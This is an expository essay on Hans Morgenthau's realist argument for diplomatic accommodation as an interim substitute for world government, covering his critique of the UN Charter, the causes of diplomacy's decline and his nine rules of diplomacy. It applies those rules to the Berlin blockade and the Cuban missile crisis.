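# Diplomacy and accommodation as the realists' interim substitute for world government

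## Why did realists turn to diplomacy in place of world government?

Classical realism is a school of thought in international relations that explains world politics by the struggle for power among states and judges a foreign policy by its prudence, meaning its likely consequences. Its best-known author, Hans J. Morgenthau (1904–1980), was a German-born lawyer who taught political science at the University of Chicago. Though remembered mostly as a theorist of power and the national interest, he thought permanent peace impossible without a world state, a single government with a monopoly of force over all nations. He also thought no one could build such a state under the conditions of his time, so he proposed an interim course that he called peace through accommodation. The great powers should settle or limit their conflicts by negotiated compromise and leave each other's vital interests intact.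 For Morgenthau, vital interests were those a state will not compromise, namely the integrity of its territory and institutions.

### Morgenthau and the realist school

Morgenthau grew up in a middle-class Jewish family in Coburg, a small Bavarian city that in 1929 became the first town in Germany to elect a Nazi council. His doctoral thesis, which appeared the same year, was about the nature and limits of international courts. He practised law in Frankfurt, taught in Geneva while Hitler consolidated his power, spent a year in Madrid and reached the United States in 1937. His first job there was as an elevator boy, according to the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow in *The Tragic Vision of Politics*.

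He therefore distrusted legal remedies for war as a specialist who had watched them fail. According to Lebow, he thought the Western democracies had encouraged German, Italian and Japanese aggression in the 1930s by relying on non-aggression treaties and the League of Nations, the predecessor of the United Nations, instead of keeping up their armed strength or combining against the three countries.

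Hans Morgenthau published his main work, *Politics Among Nations*, in September 1948. Ninety American colleges had adopted it as a textbook within seven months, according to *Politics Among Nations: Revisiting a Classic*, an essay in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, and sales reached 160,000 by 1968. The book ends with the case for accommodation.

Much of the book's vocabulary concerns what states want from power. The status quo is the existing distribution of power and territory, usually the one left by the last great war and recorded in the peace treaties. A state may defend the status quo or try to overturn it, and Morgenthau called the second policy imperialism, whatever the state's form of government. He used "balance of power" in several senses, and critics have rightly complained that he did not keep them apart. The sense that matters for his argument about peace is a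 distribution of strength in which no state can dominate the rest, because the others arm or ally against any that tries.

Morgenthau credited this mechanism with preserving the European states through most of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, but he did not think it depended on the distribution of power alone. There were many powers then, so alliances could shift. Britain could back the weaker side, and rivals could compensate one another with colonial land. Above all, Lebow stresses, rulers shared standards of conduct and accepted one another's right to exist. By the late 1940s Morgenthau thought all of this was gone. Only two great powers were left, each suspicious of the other, and one of them rejected the premises of the old order.

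Other writers of the period reached similar conclusions in different ways. George Kennan, the American diplomat who ran the State Department's planning staff, and Walter Lippmann, a newspaper columnist, both pressed for negotiated settlements with the Soviet Union and drew up proposals for Europe. Reinhold Niebuhr, a Protestant theologian and friend of Morgenthau's, attacked the hopes of the world government movement in an essay titled "The Myth of World Government". The British historian E. H. Carr had made the negotiated adjustment of power a theme of his work before the war. Carr and Morgenthau held similar views on the limits of law. Carr thought international law exists only so far as an international community recognises it as binding, according to E-International Relations' *E.H. Carr, Hans J. Morgenthau, and International Law*.

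### The call for world government

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, about six weeks after the signing of the United Nations Charter. Many writers concluded that an association of sovereign states could never control such a weapon, and they called for a world government that could. In 1946 a group of prominent members of the American Bar Association declared that the United Nations could not survive by handing major disputes back to the diplomats. The group wanted to turn the organization into a general government with power to make world law.

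In *Diplomacy* (Yale Law Journal, 1946), Morgenthau took that declaration as his example of one of two attacks on traditional diplomacy. He called those who wrote it perfectionists, because they expected foreign policy itself to disappear. Their view went back to nineteenth-century liberals such as Richard Cobden, who looked forward to a day when voters would demand "no foreign politics" of their candidates. The other camp, the legalists, kept foreign policy but wanted it to consist of upholding international law through the United Nations. Philip Noel-Baker, a British minister, told the House of Commons that his government meant to use the new institutions "to kill power politics". President Truman said in March 1946 that the United Nations should take over the questions that the American, British and Soviet leaders had been settling at their wartime meetings.

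In *Hans Morgenthau and the World State* (1968), the political scientist James P. Speer reviewed opinion polls in the United States and other Western nations. He found that support for a world government strong enough to keep the peace ranged from a large minority to a substantial majority, depending on how pollsters worded the question.

The campaign for world government nonetheless faded once the Cold War set in. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in Ethics & International Affairs, the rivalry between the two great powers made it obvious that the project was impossible, and few people in the West revived it even after thermonuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles were invented.

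### Three roads to peace

The last three parts of *Politics Among Nations* group the proposals for ending war under three headings. Limitation leaves states sovereign but restrains what they do through disarmament, collective security, international courts and the United Nations. Transformation replaces the system of sovereign states with a world state based on a world community, and accommodation means diplomacy.

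Morgenthau found limitation insufficient because each of its devices, such as disarmament and collective security, depends on the political agreement it is supposed to produce. States arm because they are in conflict, so they will not disarm until they have settled or at least contained it. Collective security, the promise by all states to resist an attack on any one of them, would require governments to fight for a status quo in which they may have no stake.

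The 1946 article applies this criticism in detail to courts and the United Nations. A court separates a dispute from its history and decides it on the merits. This does little harm within a country, where legislatures and governments deal with the wider problem, but nobody does that between countries. Morgenthau wrote that the League of Nations was legally right to expel the Soviet Union in 1939 for attacking Finland, but that the dispute was part of a much larger problem and treating it as a separate case nearly led to disaster. Britain and France were ready to send troops to help the Finns, and only Sweden's refusal to let the troops cross its territory kept Britain and France from fighting Germany and the Soviet Union at the same time.

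The law itself was also usually clear. When Hitler demanded the Sudetenland in 1938 and Danzig in 1939, every government involved knew the legal status of each. They disagreed about whether the law should change, which a judge has no rule for deciding.

Morgenthau's narrower argument about the UN Charter is the strongest part of the article. Article 33 obliges the parties to a dispute to try negotiation and other peaceful means "first of all". The Security Council cannot make a binding decision on a matter of substance without the consent of all five permanent members. If the majority tried to coerce one of the five, the organisation would become a military alliance against that member. The Charter therefore depends on continuing unity among the great powers, but no clause explains how they are to reach or keep it. Morgenthau thought the only available answer was the old one of regular negotiation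 between foreign ministries. He pointed out that the American, British and Soviet leaders had accepted this at Yalta in 1945, when they arranged for their foreign ministers to meet every three or four months.

This shows that the United Nations, though not useless, could not replace bargaining among the powers whose agreement it needed. The Security Council's record in disputes between permanent members has given little reason to revise that judgement.

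Morgenthau thought that transforming sovereign states into a world state would be sufficient for peace but was unavailable. He accepted the world government movement's central claim that sovereign states will sooner or later fight. But he argued that peace within a country depends on more than the overwhelming force that advocates of world government proposed to create. It depends just as much on citizens caring more for the whole society than for their own section of it, and expecting something like justice from its institutions. These attitudes would have to exist before a world state was created. Morgenthau used "world community" to mean loyalties, moral standards and habits of cooperation that people share across nations strongly enough to support a common government. Without such a community, he expected a world government to face a choice between collapse and civil war.

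He considered two ways around the difficulty and rejected both. A conqueror could unite the world by force, but would then have to keep control of it by force. Federation on the model of Switzerland or the United States looked more attractive, but he thought the Americans of 1787 were already one people, with a common language and political tradition, and had only exchanged one common government for another.

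To show that the world had no comparable foundation, Morgenthau borrowed a test from John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English philosopher. Mill asked of any form of government whether the people are willing to accept it, whether they are willing and able to do what is necessary to preserve it, and whether they are willing and able to do what it requires of them. Morgenthau answered no to all three. The polls that Speer collected are evidence against Morgenthau's answer on acceptance, at least in the West. They do not measure the harder matter of whether people would pay a world government's taxes, serve in its forces and obey when it ruled against their own country. They also leave out the Soviet bloc, where world government was never a public issue before the 1980s.

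### The argument for diplomacy

With limitation inadequate and transformation out of reach, the case for accommodation runs as follows.

1. Permanent peace requires a world state, because sovereign states in competition for power will eventually go to war.
2. A world state requires a world community, because force alone cannot hold a society together.
3. No such community exists.
4. It cannot grow while the great powers stand on the edge of war with each other.
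5. Diplomacy must therefore first reduce the tension between them.

The conclusion keeps the world state as the goal and makes diplomacy the precondition for reaching it. Speer, a critic, summarized the position in much the same way. Lebow, who is more sympathetic, even says that Morgenthau saw the chief purpose of international relations theory after 1945 as persuading statesmen that they had to move beyond the national state and accept some form of supranational authority.

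The realists' case for diplomacy depends heavily on the claim that community cannot grow on the edge of war. If it could, people could work on building community directly, as many hoped to do after 1945. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, was to bring peoples closer through exchange and understanding, and other agencies would accustom them to working together on health, food and labour. Morgenthau thought neither effort could succeed before a political settlement. Nations that know each other well have often fought, and governments that expect war care little about a common interest in public health. This argument is plausible for the two superpowers of 1948 but less so for Western Europe, where France and West Germany began pooling their coal and steel in the early 1950s, though they did so under American protection and after a war that had settled which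 of them could threaten the other.

Diplomacy also seems to need some of the community it is supposed to help create. In a later version of the text, abridged in IR Folks from Times Past's *The Nine Rules of Diplomacy* (2011), Morgenthau wrote that the two blocs must give up trying to impose their creeds on the world before a moral consensus can develop within which "a peace-preserving diplomacy will have a chance to grow". He similarly thought that the old balance of power had worked because the rulers of Europe already shared standards of conduct.

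The objection loses much of its force because diplomacy needs far less agreement than a world community does. Morgenthau drew a comparison with the religious wars of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, which ended when Catholics and Protestants accepted that they had to live side by side. Neither side had to give up its church or accept a common government. Rivals can come to this kind of toleration out of exhaustion or fear, but whether it ever develops into anything larger is more doubtful. According to *Echoes of a Forgotten Past*, a review essay on the realists and international law, Speer thought that Morgenthau had described a world of states driven by the lust for power and then prescribed a remedy suited to much more reasonable states.

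### What the programme promises

Accommodation is meant, in the short term, to prevent general war, that is, war among the great powers. It relies on the ordinary tools of persuasion, compromise and the threat of force, which War on the Rocks' *Morgenthau, On Diplomacy* lists along with Morgenthau's four tasks and nine rules for diplomats. In the long term it offers only a chance for a world community to grow, and Morgenthau set no date for this and offered no guarantee.

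The two promises call for different kinds of evidence. The Cold War offers forty years of direct evidence on whether negotiation can help keep great powers from fighting, though it is debatable how much of the credit belongs to the negotiators and how much to nuclear weapons. It offers much less evidence about the growth of a world community, which might take centuries if it happens at all. A government can also accept the first promise without caring about the second. Soviet and American leaders hardly needed to believe in a world state to negotiate, since avoiding a great war was reason enough.

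Morgenthau felt the need for a world state more strongly over time. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, he and Niebuhr both concluded around 1960 that the nuclear revolution had made one logically necessary. He published five editions of his textbook, and Kenneth W. Thompson revised a sixth after Morgenthau's death. The second edition added the "Six Principles of Political Realism", which many students now mistake for the whole of his thought. The 1948 edition had eight rules of diplomacy. Later editions had nine, and added the American war in Indochina to the examples of what to avoid.

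The later text that IR Folks from Times Past copies includes a point about security that is its most important addition to the case for accommodation. Before the nuclear age, a nation could use diplomacy "to purchase its security at the expense of another nation". In the nuclear age, diplomacy could make one nation safe from nuclear destruction only by making all of them safe, unless the atomic balance shifted radically in one nation's favour.

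## What would it take to revive diplomacy?

Morgenthau's programme depended on diplomacy, which he thought was in decay. By diplomacy he meant the making and carrying out of foreign policy at every level, from the head of government to the junior attaché. He ranked its quality above armies, industry and population among the things that make a nation powerful. *Phronesis, Morgenthau and Diplomacy* (Lang, 2013) quotes him calling the other factors "the raw material out of which the power of a nation is fashioned". The diplomat turns that material into influence over other governments.

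### What diplomats do

Morgenthau gave diplomacy four tasks, which War on the Rocks lists in his order. A government must set its objectives in light of the power it has or could raise, assess the objectives and power of other nations, work out how compatible those objectives are with its own, and choose means suited to pursuing its own. A government that overrates its strength takes on commitments it cannot honour, and one that underrates a rival may enter a war it would otherwise have avoided.

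Accommodation happens mainly when governments compare objectives, which *Politics Among Nations* treats as a series of questions. When two powers want incompatible things, one government first asks whether its own objective is vital. If not, it can drop the objective or trade it away. If so, it asks whether the rival's objective is vital to the rival, and if not, it offers something of equal value if the rival gives way. When both objectives are vital, the two powers are close to war, though they may still be able to redefine their interests so that both fit. The procedure assumes that governments know which of their interests are vital. They have every reason to call all of them vital while bargaining, and a good diplomat has to see through this.

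Morgenthau thought a great power could seldom justify relying on only one of diplomacy's three means: persuasion, compromise and the threat of force. If it only threatens, it leaves the rival no way out except war or surrender. Persuasion and compromise without visible strength give a determined rival little reason to settle.

Morgenthau also described three functions of the diplomat abroad. As a symbol, an ambassador stands for his country at ceremonies and receptions, and the host government's treatment of him is a public measure of his country's prestige. As a legal agent, he signs treaties, protects his fellow citizens and votes at conferences as his government instructs. As a political agent, he reports on the host government and negotiates with it. Morgenthau compared the foreign ministry to the brain of foreign policy and the diplomats to its eyes, ears and mouth. The political function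 matters most for peace, because a government can hardly judge a rival's aims without good reports. A famous American example is Kennan's long telegram from the Moscow embassy in February 1946, which shaped Washington's view of Soviet conduct for years.

### Why diplomacy declined

Resident embassies developed when dispatches took days or weeks to arrive and ambassadors had to use their own judgement. The telegraph, and later the telephone and the aeroplane, let ministers direct ambassadors daily or go themselves. Steury's *Under the Wire*, a review of David Paull Nickles's history of the telegraph, describes Victorian diplomats who were unused to sustained work and suddenly had to encode, encipher and decipher a growing number of messages. The Observer Research Foundation notes that diplomats have since lost their exclusive role as gatekeepers between governments. Nobody can reverse this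 cause of diplomacy's decline, but it may be the least serious for Morgenthau's purposes. A foreign minister who flies to a rival's capital is still practising diplomacy, with more authority than an ambassador, though usually with less knowledge of the place.

Distrust of diplomats is much older than the belief that the world could do without them. To separate the two, Morgenthau opened his 1946 article with a story about the old contempt for diplomats. When the Russian ambassador died at the Congress of Vienna, the Austrian statesman Metternich supposedly asked what his motive could have been. Paul Reinsch, an American political scientist, thought in 1922 that administrative conferences might replace diplomatic conversations. He recalled a proposal, made when Portugal became a republic, to abolish its diplomatic posts and leave its foreign business to consuls. The First World War had strengthened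 the belief that diplomats were unnecessary, since many people blamed the war on secret alliances.

The League of Nations and the United Nations then moved many disputes into councils and assemblies, where delegates spoke to an audience and voted. Morgenthau called this "diplomacy by parliamentary procedures" and counted it as another cause of diplomacy's decline.

He also thought the two superpowers were new to diplomacy. The United States had produced brilliant diplomats when it was young and weak, but for most of the next century the oceans allowed it to neglect diplomacy. The Bolsheviks drove out most of the tsar's diplomats, and under Stalin a Soviet envoy who showed initiative risked his career and possibly his life. His criticism of the United States was already becoming outdated in 1948, because the State Department by then had a group of Russian specialists, including Kennan.

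The last cause was the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union. In *Interest & Conscience in Modern Diplomacy*, a lecture in Morgenthau's memory, the former Israeli foreign minister Abba Eban (1985) quoted Morgenthau's 1948 judgement that between the two powers "diplomacy has nothing with which to operate". Each believed that its creed had to prevail, and neither could retreat without giving up something it considered vital or advance without risking war. Each would therefore take persuasion for trickery and compromise for treason.

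If this was literally true, Morgenthau could not justify ending his book with a case for diplomacy. But he treated the attitude as something statesmen could change, and his first rule for diplomats is to give up the crusading spirit. The Berlin blockade soon gave reason to think he had overstated the problem.

### The United Nations and the old diplomacy

The legalists, who wanted law to replace power politics, could appeal to the UN Charter, so Morgenthau went through it article by article in 1946 to show that it still rested on traditional diplomacy.

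He began with the League. Its Covenant sent certain disputes to arbitration only if diplomacy could not settle them satisfactorily. Jean Ray, the leading commentator on the Covenant, warned governments against threatening an appeal to the League in the middle of a negotiation. Greece objected on similar grounds in 1928, when Albania took a dispute to the League's Council while the two countries were still negotiating.

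The Charter gives traditional methods an even clearer priority, on his reading.

| Article | Provision | Morgenthau's inference |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | The Security Council has "primary responsibility" for keeping the peace | This is a general principle, which the later articles qualify |
| 33 | The parties to a dispute must first try negotiation or other peaceful means | Diplomacy comes before the Council |
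| 36 | The Council should consider any procedure the parties have already adopted | The Council supports diplomacy and does not displace it |
| 37 | The parties must bring a dispute to the Council if those means fail | The Council is a second resort |
| 51 | Members keep the right of collective self-defence | Governments must be able to negotiate alliances in advance |
| 52 | Members should try to settle local disputes through regional bodies first | Diplomats have to create and run those bodies, and nearly every dispute has a region |

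Events soon confirmed Morgenthau's inference from Article 51. Twelve governments cited the article when they founded NATO in 1949, and the Soviet bloc did the same in the Warsaw Pact of 1955. He was less convincing on Article 53, which forbids regional bodies to use force without the Council's authorisation. He thought the restriction was merely verbal, because one of the powers behind any regional action would usually hold a veto in the Council. But a veto can only block a Council decision, so it could not secure the authorisation that Article 53 requires. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without authorisation because Russia and China would have vetoed a resolution granting it.

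In 1815 the four powers that had defeated Napoleon agreed to meet "at fixed periods" to consult on their common interests. Morgenthau noted that the Yalta arrangement for regular meetings of foreign ministers had almost the same form, and he thought it was as important for the old diplomacy as Article 24 was for the new.

Two years later, *Politics Among Nations* added that the victors of 1918 had drawn up peace treaties and founded the League at the same time, so the League had a settlement to protect. The victors of 1945 founded the United Nations to protect a status quo they had yet to agree on. They signed treaties with Italy and Germany's smaller allies in 1947 but could not agree on one for Germany, the country that mattered most. Morgenthau knew that an agreed settlement would not have been enough. Britain and France had signed the Treaty of Versailles and then quarrelled for years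 over how strictly to enforce it. But the lack of a settlement after 1945 does explain why the Security Council could not do what its founders asked of it.

### Publicity, majority decision and fragmentation

Morgenthau named three vices that governments would have to give up for diplomacy to revive, and he thought publicity did the most obvious damage. A negotiator normally opens by asking for more than he expects to get, then gives ground in exchange for concessions. If the public hears the opening demand, it will see every later concession as a defeat. The negotiator therefore either holds to his first position or loses face, and the talks turn into propaganda.

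The Berlin blockade allows a rough comparison between public debate and private talks. The Soviet Union cut the land routes to the western sectors of the city in June 1948. The Western powers took the matter to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union vetoed a compromise resolution in October after public debate. In February 1949 Philip Jessup, an American delegate, quietly asked the Soviet representative, Yakov Malik, whether Stalin had meant anything by leaving the Berlin currency dispute out of an interview. Malik replied a month later that the omission was no accident. Their private talks led to an agreement on 4 May 1949, and the blockade ended eight days later.

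Privacy was not the only reason for the settlement, since the airlift had kept the western sectors supplied through the winter and Stalin had a better reason to settle in 1949 than in October 1948. Yet the two governments managed to bargain even though they were as hostile as Morgenthau had described. The conversation also started at the United Nations, which supports his view that the organization's main value lay in giving rival diplomats a place to meet without attracting attention.

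Majority decision fails for a different reason. Within a country, the losing side usually accepts a vote because it shares a constitution with the winners and may win next time. A great power that loses a vote in an international assembly has no such loyalty, and the vote gives it a grievance without making it weaker. On 1 February 1951 the UN General Assembly condemned communist China as an aggressor in Korea by 44 votes to 7, with 9 abstentions. India, which had been trying to mediate, voted against. The resolution did not move China. Kennan sounded out Malik in private that spring, and in July the military commanders on the two sides began armistice talks. The vote can hardly have been a serious obstacle to talks that began within months, but it did nothing to bring them about.

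Morgenthau used "fragmentation" to mean treating each dispute as a separate case. His article contrasted the 1946 crisis over Iran with the 1878 Congress of Berlin. Soviet troops had stayed in northern Iran past the agreed withdrawal date, and Iran complained to the Security Council. In Morgenthau's view, the Council spent its time on procedure and never faced the wider rivalry between the Soviet Union and the West, of which Iran was one part. The diplomats of 1878 faced a similar conflict between Britain and Russia after Russia defeated the Ottoman Empire, but they dealt with the whole region at once. They shrank the large Bulgarian state that Russia had created, let Austria-Hungary occupy Bosnia and left Russia with part of its gains, so each power could offset its losses in one place with gains in another.

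The comparison is less favourable to the old diplomacy than he suggested. Romania, which had fought on Russia's side, had to give Russia territory. A power that trades one issue for another often gives away somebody else's land, so small states have good reason to prefer a council that hears their case separately. Iran itself did fairly well. Soviet troops left in May 1946, after Iran's prime minister had negotiated directly with Moscow and offered it an oil concession. His parliament refused to ratify the concession the next year. Direct bargaining helped, but so probably did American pressure and the attention the Council had drawn to the case.

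### Secrecy and democratic control

One objection to Morgenthau's case for private negotiation is that it takes foreign policy out of democratic control. Woodrow Wilson had promised "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at", and the secret treaties of the First World War gave people good reason to want them. Morgenthau replied that a democratic government must disclose the results of its negotiations so that citizens can judge its policy, but that they do not need to hear the bargaining. Wilson came to much the same view. He explained in 1918 that he had meant to rule out secret agreements, not private discussions, and at Paris the following year he negotiated behind closed doors.

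The distinction between private negotiations and secret agreements gives sensible results in many cases. *The Case for Privacy in Diplomatic Negotiations* takes its lessons from the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, the 1993 Oslo accords between Israel and the Palestinians, and the 1998 Good Friday agreement in Northern Ireland. The negotiators met in private in all three, but the results were public. State conventions ratified the American constitution, and voters on both sides of the Irish border approved the 1998 agreement in referendums. In Yemen, by contrast, the agreement itself was secret, which violates Morgenthau's principle. According to The National's *Is open diplomacy possible?*, leaked American cables revealed that President Saleh had told his people and parliament that Yemen's own forces were responsible for American airstrikes against al-Qaeda.

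An essay in E-International Relations claims that open diplomacy produces better results than secret diplomacy, contrasting the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe, with the Treaty of Versailles. The comparison shows little about secrecy, because the Marshall Plan distributed American money, while the negotiators at Versailles were distributing losses and had excluded Germany from the talks.

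Some settlements depend on a secret promise, which is more damaging to Morgenthau's distinction between talks and agreements. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's brother privately assured the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey, and the administration hid this from the public for years. Anyone who thinks the secret promise helped prevent a nuclear war has to accept that Morgenthau's distinction will sometimes fail. Publishing such promises later is a poor remedy for voters. The State Department aims to publish its main diplomatic records within 25 or 30 years, but E-International Relations found it more than 40 years behind on records from the late 1970s.

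Publishing a finished agreement also lets citizens only accept or reject it, though this can still be a real check. American treaties need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and *Diplomacy, Secret*, an encyclopedia entry, cites Wilson as a president whose agreements collapsed because he would not compromise with critics at home. Negotiators who know that a legislature must approve the result have a reason to consult it early.

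Morgenthau had deeper doubts about the public than this argument needs. In *Why Public Opinion Matters in the Making of Foreign Policy*, an excerpt from his textbook, he argues that the popular mind reasons in terms of absolute good and evil and wants quick results, while the statesman must be able to wait and to accept small losses for large gains. He still thought governments should compromise with public opinion on inessentials, fight for the minimum that good policy requires, and try to lead opinion so that demagogues do not. But Lang reports that he also told students that only a small minority of people are capable of governing. *Death of the Statesman as Tragic Hero* (2016) criticises Morgenthau's early work for making the statesman answerable chiefly to his own conscience, and for overlooking how much the New Deal and the Second World War had changed the institutions in which presidents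 made foreign policy.

The Vietnam War was awkward for Morgenthau's view of the statesman. Trained officials escalated it, and by 1965 he was arguing against them at university meetings and on television. According to the encyclopedia entry, open debate made Nixon change his plans for a further escalation in October 1969. Private negotiation is compatible with democracy if the public can judge the result, but Vietnam raised the prior question of whether the United States should have been pursuing its aims there at all. Voters can help answer that question only if their government tells them what it wants before it starts to bargain.

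## What are the rules of diplomacy, and how do they work in a crisis?

Morgenthau ended his chapters on diplomacy with a list of rules for bargaining. He added the ninth, on public opinion, after the 1948 edition. The later text divides the list into four fundamental rules, which make compromise possible, and five prerequisites, which give a compromise some chance of success.

The fundamental rules are:

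1. Drop the crusading spirit, which means conducting foreign policy as a mission to impose one's own political creed on the world.
2. Define the aims of foreign policy by the national interest, and back them with adequate power.
3. Look at the political scene from the point of view of other nations.
4. Be willing to compromise on everything that is not vital.

The prerequisites of compromise are:

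5. Give up worthless rights for the sake of real advantages.
6. Never take up a position from which you cannot retreat without losing face or advance without grave risk.
7. Never let a weak ally decide for you.
8. Keep the armed forces the instrument of foreign policy, not its master.
9. Lead public opinion and do not become its slave.

Morgenthau drew several of these rules from past failures, such as those of France in 1870 and of Austria and Germany in 1914, which took positions they could not leave without humiliation or hold without war. For the rule on rights, he drew on Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century British politician, who cared less whether Parliament had a right to make its subjects miserable than whether it had an interest in making them happy.

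His example of a weak ally is Turkey in 1853. The European powers had almost agreed on a compromise between Turkey and Russia, but the Turks knew that Britain and France would support them in a war and did their best to provoke one. This account is one-sided, because Russia had already occupied Turkish territory on the Danube, and Britain and France abandoned the compromise after learning how Russia meant to interpret it.

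The rule about soldiers assumes that generals and diplomats think differently. A general has to break the enemy's will and therefore thinks in terms of victory and defeat, while a diplomat tries to bend a rival's will only as far as his own country's vital interests require. Not all generals fit this description. In 1951 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, supported President Truman when he dismissed General MacArthur, who wanted to extend the Korean War to China.

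### Why the order matters

Morgenthau thought governments had to follow the fundamental rules in sequence. In the text that IR Folks from Times Past reproduces, he argues that a nation can see its own interests rationally only after it stops crusading, and can see a rival's interests objectively only once it feels secure in its own. He adds that neither side will compromise on anything, "however minor", until both feel secure.

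A government that breaks the first rule cannot follow the other three. A government that wants its creed to prevail everywhere cannot rank its interests, since it counts every country that rejects the creed as a loss. It will not accept that its rival has a legitimate claim to security, because it wants to get rid of the rival's system of government. The five prerequisites are then of no use. A government that gives up the crusade can decide which areas it has to defend and withdraw from exposed positions near its rival. This is the basis of Morgenthau's argument for spheres of influence.

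Morgenthau's sequence is too strict for single bargains. The Berlin settlement of 1949 came while each side still wanted its own creed to prevail and neither felt secure. Governments can put a crusade aside for one dispute and continue it elsewhere. The sequence fits lasting settlements better, because a crusading government that has compromised in one place has no reason to be content with the compromise once the immediate danger is over.

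### Security in the nuclear age

Nuclear weapons changed the second rule more than the others. Before 1945 a state could often make itself safer by making a neighbour weaker, as Germany did when it took Alsace and Lorraine from France in 1871. The victim might want revenge, but it could not destroy the victor within hours.

If one of two nuclear powers gains the ability to destroy most of the other's missiles in a surprise attack, the weaker power has a reason to fire first in a crisis, before it loses them. The stronger power knows this and has a reason to strike even sooner, so both are in more danger than before. This supports Morgenthau's view that diplomacy must now make all nations safe or none. His one exception, a radical shift in the atomic balance, presumably meant an advantage so great that the weaker side could not retaliate.

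Morgenthau wanted a government to settle its own interests first, under the second rule, and then consider its rival's, under the third. But if a frightened rival is itself a danger, a government cannot tell whether a new weapon or base makes it safer until it knows how the rival will see it. In the nuclear age, a government therefore has to apply the two rules together.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a good test of the exception. Robert McNamara, then the American defence secretary, later estimated that the United States had about 5,000 strategic nuclear warheads to the Soviet Union's 300. President Kennedy still did not think he could attack safely, because a handful of surviving Soviet missiles could have killed millions of Americans.

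### The crisis of October 1962

In April 1961 the United States landed a force of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, but the landing failed. It also put fifteen Jupiter missiles in Turkey, from where they could hit Moscow with nuclear warheads. In May 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, decided to send nuclear missiles to Cuba in secret. He wanted to deter another invasion and make up for the American lead in long-range missiles. An American spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October, and President Kennedy learned of them two days later.

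Kennedy's advisers, known as ExComm, debated for five days. According to The New York Review of Books, none of them wanted to ignore the missiles. They did not know how many missiles were ready to fire, how the NATO allies would react or what Khrushchev would do in reply. An air strike might miss some of the sites and lead to a Soviet response from Cuba or against Berlin. A naval blockade would stop further deliveries and still allow an invasion later. Kennedy chose the blockade and announced it on television on 22 October. He called it a "quarantine" because a blockade is an act of war.

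The Soviet ships carrying weapons stopped or turned back. On 26 October Khrushchev sent Kennedy a private letter that in effect offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter, which also demanded that the United States remove the Jupiters from Turkey. Later that day a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American spy plane and killed its pilot.

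Kennedy publicly accepted the first letter's offer to withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba, provided that the United Nations could verify the withdrawal. That evening his brother Robert answered the second letter privately, telling the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would be gone in four or five months if the Soviet government kept this secret. Khrushchev announced on 28 October that he would withdraw the missiles.

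### The four fundamental rules in practice

Both governments had been crusading over Cuba before the crisis. The Kennedy administration followed the Bay of Pigs with a campaign of sabotage against Castro's government, and Khrushchev felt bound to protect the first communist state in the Americas. During the crisis, fear of nuclear war led both men to put the question of Cuba's government aside. Kennedy demanded the removal of the missiles and left Castro in power. Khrushchev wrote in his first letter that the two sides should settle their ideological differences by peaceful competition. Neither changed his mind about the other's system, and Kennedy approved new sabotage operations against Cuba in June 1963.

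It is less clear that Kennedy defined his aim by the national interest. McNamara told ExComm that the missiles made little difference to the military balance, but Zbigniew Brzezinski, a specialist on the Soviet Union at Columbia University, thought they threatened the physical integrity of the United States (*Shifting Fortunes, Shifting Allies*, Worldview, November 1962). Kennedy did at least keep his aim narrow, and he had ample power to achieve it. The US Navy controlled the Caribbean, and the army assembled more than 100,000 men for an invasion. Khrushchev, by contrast, had tried to gain security by making the United States less secure, and had made his own country less safe.

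Kennedy was slow to see the matter from Moscow's side. Schwarz (2013), in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, disputes the popular story that the Soviet Union acted without provocation. On the first day of the crisis, Kennedy remarked that it was as if the United States had suddenly put such missiles in Turkey, and McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, had to remind him that it had. By 27 October Kennedy was telling his advisers that, to any rational man, trading the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba would "look like a very fair trade". Many people outside the United States already thought so. According to the same issue of Worldview, the Manchester Guardian had written that what was sauce for Cuba was sauce for Turkey.

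Kennedy also had the kind of help Morgenthau expected from diplomats. Llewellyn Thompson, who had just returned from five years as ambassador in Moscow, told him that Khrushchev mainly needed to be able to say he had saved Cuba from invasion. Thompson was right about this, though he opposed giving up the Jupiters.

The concessions fit the fourth rule well. The Jupiters were obsolete and easy to destroy on the ground, and the United States planned to replace them with missiles on submarines. The promise not to invade Cuba was a larger concession because it ruled out an option many American officials wanted to keep, but Kennedy did not consider the overthrow of Castro worth a war. Khrushchev gave up the missiles, which he had wanted badly, and kept an allied government in Cuba.

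### Rights, retreat and allies

The Soviet Union had as much legal right to put missiles in Cuba as the United States had to put them in Turkey. Khrushchev could have announced the deployment, as Castro wanted, and defended it on those grounds. Instead he hid the missiles and denied that they existed. Time's *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, which six of Kennedy's former advisers wrote in 1982, attributes much of the allies' support to proof that the Soviet government was doing what it had repeatedly denied.

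The American government's lawyers worked to make the blockade as compatible as possible with international law. In *International Law*, the French sociologist Raymond Aron thought they could make a case from precedent, but he began by recalling that Frederick the Great seized Silesia first and left his jurists to justify it. Aron was describing a government that used law to support a policy it had already chosen. Morgenthau would have had no objection, since he warned only against letting a legal claim dictate the policy. Kennedy was also willing to forgo rights he claimed. He let a Soviet tanker through the blockade on 25 October, and the first ship the navy boarded was a Lebanese freighter under Soviet charter.

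Kennedy had broken the rule about keeping a line of retreat a month before he knew of the missiles. The Wilson Quarterly's *Cuban Missile Crisis Legacies and Lessons* (1982) describes how Senator Kenneth Keating and other Republicans attacked him over Cuba as the congressional elections approached. On 13 September he told a press conference that the Soviet arms there were no serious threat, but that the United States would act if Cuba became a significant offensive base. Theodore Sorensen, his speechwriter, later said that Kennedy had drawn the line where he thought the Soviets would not go. When he learned that they had already crossed it, he could not accept the missiles without a humiliating retreat.

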